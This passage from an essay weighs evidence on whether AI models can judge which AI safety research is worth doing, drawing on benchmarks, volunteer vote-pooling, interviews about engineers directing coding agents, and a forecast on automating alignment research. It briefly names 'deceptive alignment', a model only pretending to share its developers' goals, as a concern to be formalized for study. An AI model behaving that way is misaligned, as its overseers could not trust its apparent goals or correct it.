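In TasteVal, a model gets feedback on a poor choice and can try something else. Opus 5 proposed about 22 experiments per run. In TASTE, it had no results to look at when it judged a project that would take two people four months.

Expert opinion is a weaker standard than measured results. Researchers may prefer a proposal that would fail, and a model with better judgment than theirs would score lower for disagreeing with them. But nobody can yet measure whether a study of deception in today's models will help with the models of 2030, so expert opinion may be the only standard available. Measured results also can't show whether a problem was worth solving.

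Other evidence suggests that models are weaker at choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the political scientist's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with what researchers in the same fields went on to do. The models found the right general topics but reached only 18% of the human level at matching specific ideas. Reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that most of these were not neglected opportunities.

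Models may not be good at filtering each other's ideas either. *rTaste* (2026) cites research showing that they are strongly biased toward approving proposals.

People can do some of the filtering instead. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues had a model write 40 proposals, chose the best two themselves, and entered them in the selection process for Anthropic's research fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74. The selectors did not notice that a model had written them. The models are now about a year old, but these results for the best two of 40 suggest that most of the proposals were not very good.

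### Pooling many people's judgments

Galaxy Zoo combines many casual votes into a reliable answer, and volunteers could vote on research proposals in the same way. Suppose that each pair of proposals has a correct answer and that each judge finds it with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two judges then agree with probability

**q² + (1 − q)²**

The 53% agreement before discussion would mean that each judge is right about 62% of the time. A majority of 11 such judges would be right about 80% of the time. If beginners are right only 55% of the time, a majority of 11 beginners would be right 63% of the time.

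The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. People who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them doesn't help. Baig and colleagues averaged each confident researcher's scores with their discussion partner's. Agreement with other researchers was 57%, compared with 59% without averaging. The test covered only 44 comparisons and two people at a time, so a larger and more varied crowd might still do better.

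Talking helped more than averaging, and the recordings suggest why. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9%, one did not know about earlier work, and in 6%, both found the text confusing. A short conversation can clear up most of these problems. Volunteers could also catch them by checking proposals for unclear wording and searching for earlier studies, though models can do much of this too.

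The larger causes are harder to remove. In 23% of disagreements, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how a technique would work in a new situation. In 21%, they gave different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty. An experiment could settle the first kind of disagreement. The second is about priorities, and a vote would show what volunteers care about but not who is right.

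Pooling also takes a lot of time. In TASTE, four researchers each spent ten minutes on each of 135 proposals, which came to about 90 hours of expert work for 92 usable labels. If an agent can run small versions of two competing ideas overnight, that will often be a better way to choose between them than an hour of discussion.

### Senior and junior engineers with the same agents

MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 about the skills they need. The interviewees reported that senior engineers get much more out of coding agents than junior ones. Senior engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell it what to change. Junior engineers often accept the code as it is, and somebody has to rewrite it later.

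The organizations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work and more people who can choose research directions and manage AI agents. MATS Research called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. Many organizations lacked senior staff to teach it, so they preferred to hire people who already needed little supervision.

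This is discouraging for beginners who hope to move from small tasks to judgment, but the evidence is fairly weak. MATS Research describes its report as a summary of impressions, not a quantitative study, and had not formally checked its 2024 predictions when a reader asked how well they had held up. The interviews also took place about a year ago. If agents now write better-designed code, accepting it uncritically does less harm, and senior engineers' advantage in correcting it may have shrunk.

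### Africa's forecast after nine months

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), David Africa predicted that agents would take over almost all well-specified technical work in AI safety research within 6 to 12 months. Africa thought setting research priorities would probably be the last part they took over.

The step just before that was what Africa called formalization, which here means turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to study and has nothing to do with Lean. For example, researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Before anyone can test for it, somebody has to define it precisely enough to be sure the test measures the right thing. A model can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa expected that for at least 18 months, until September 2027, people would be the ones judging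 which definition captured the real concern. Africa therefore advised funders to stop paying for the capacity to run experiments and to invest in researchers with good taste.

Half of that period has passed, and the forecast about judgment has held up so far. Models did worse than researchers on TASTE, and Zhong and colleagues found them far behind at matching specific ideas. The newest models that Hall and Myers tested beat a leading political scientist at designing studies but mostly not at picking questions, which is closer to the judgment Africa had in mind. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model that did best on TasteVal, described it as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers".

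None of this tests the forecast directly, because no study asked models to choose between rival definitions of the same concern. Africa called the quantitative evidence thin and asked for benchmarks. Some closer benchmarks now exist. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined three benchmarks of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle, such as those in philosophy. METR (2026) used one of the three, a collection of arguments with ratings, when it tested Opus 5.5.

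The remaining nine months are less certain. TasteVal's multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the ability to judge formalizations improved that quickly, it would be eight times better by September 2027, though nobody has shown that the two abilities improve together. Africa also warned that a new way to check such judgments could suddenly make them much easier to automate.

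Africa's forecast about technical work looks slightly too fast. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents still completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

### Learning judgment while agents run the experiments

Even if beginners lack judgment now, agents may help them acquire it faster. People learn which experiments are worth running largely by choosing some and seeing what happens. A beginner who needs two weeks to code and run each experiment sees about 26 results a year. If an agent can run one a day, the same person could see 26 in a month. Volunteers would then no longer need years of programming practice before they could start developing this judgment.

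TasteVal shows that people can work at this pace. The best expert on each task proposed an average of 49 experiments, and the median expert worked for 67 hours in total. The experts wrote none of the experiments' code. Some volunteers can afford the computing, since 40 hours on the chip cost $100 at Jaffe and Sherburn's rates, although the coding agent cost extra.

The experts may also have learned something. A monitoring model rejected experiments that were too vague for the coding agent to carry out or that broke other rules, and the rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten. But three-quarters of the rejections were for vague descriptions, so the experts may have learned to write clearer instructions without getting better at choosing experiments. They were also experienced researchers, and there still seems to be no evidence that beginners learn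 judgment faster by directing agents. A trial could test this by comparing newcomers who direct agents with newcomers who write their own code.

However, some evidence suggests that AI help can limit what beginners learn. Novice birdwatchers learned less when an AI assistant identified the birds for them, and the junior engineers in the MATS interviews tended to accept what agents gave them. A beginner who asks an agent which experiment to run and what the result means gets little practice at choosing experiments or interpreting results.

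Beginners could avoid this by writing down, before each run, what they expect and what result would make them stop. Opus 5 often did both when Jaffe and Sherburn made it think for longer between experiments. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, although the increase could be due to chance. Beginners could also copy the best experts and repeat an early experiment to see how much its result varies.

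Strategic taste is harder to practice because it may take years to find out whether a research direction was useful. Beginners could score the TASTE proposals and compare their reasons with the researchers' comments, which Baig and colleagues share with AI safety researchers on request. This would give beginners quick feedback, although the ten researchers often disagreed with each other.

Models can learn from similar exercises. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on pairs of ideas whose benchmark results were already known. After training, they predicted the better-performing idea more accurately than much larger models did. Volunteers who record their predictions and results to improve their own judgment would also produce training data for models.
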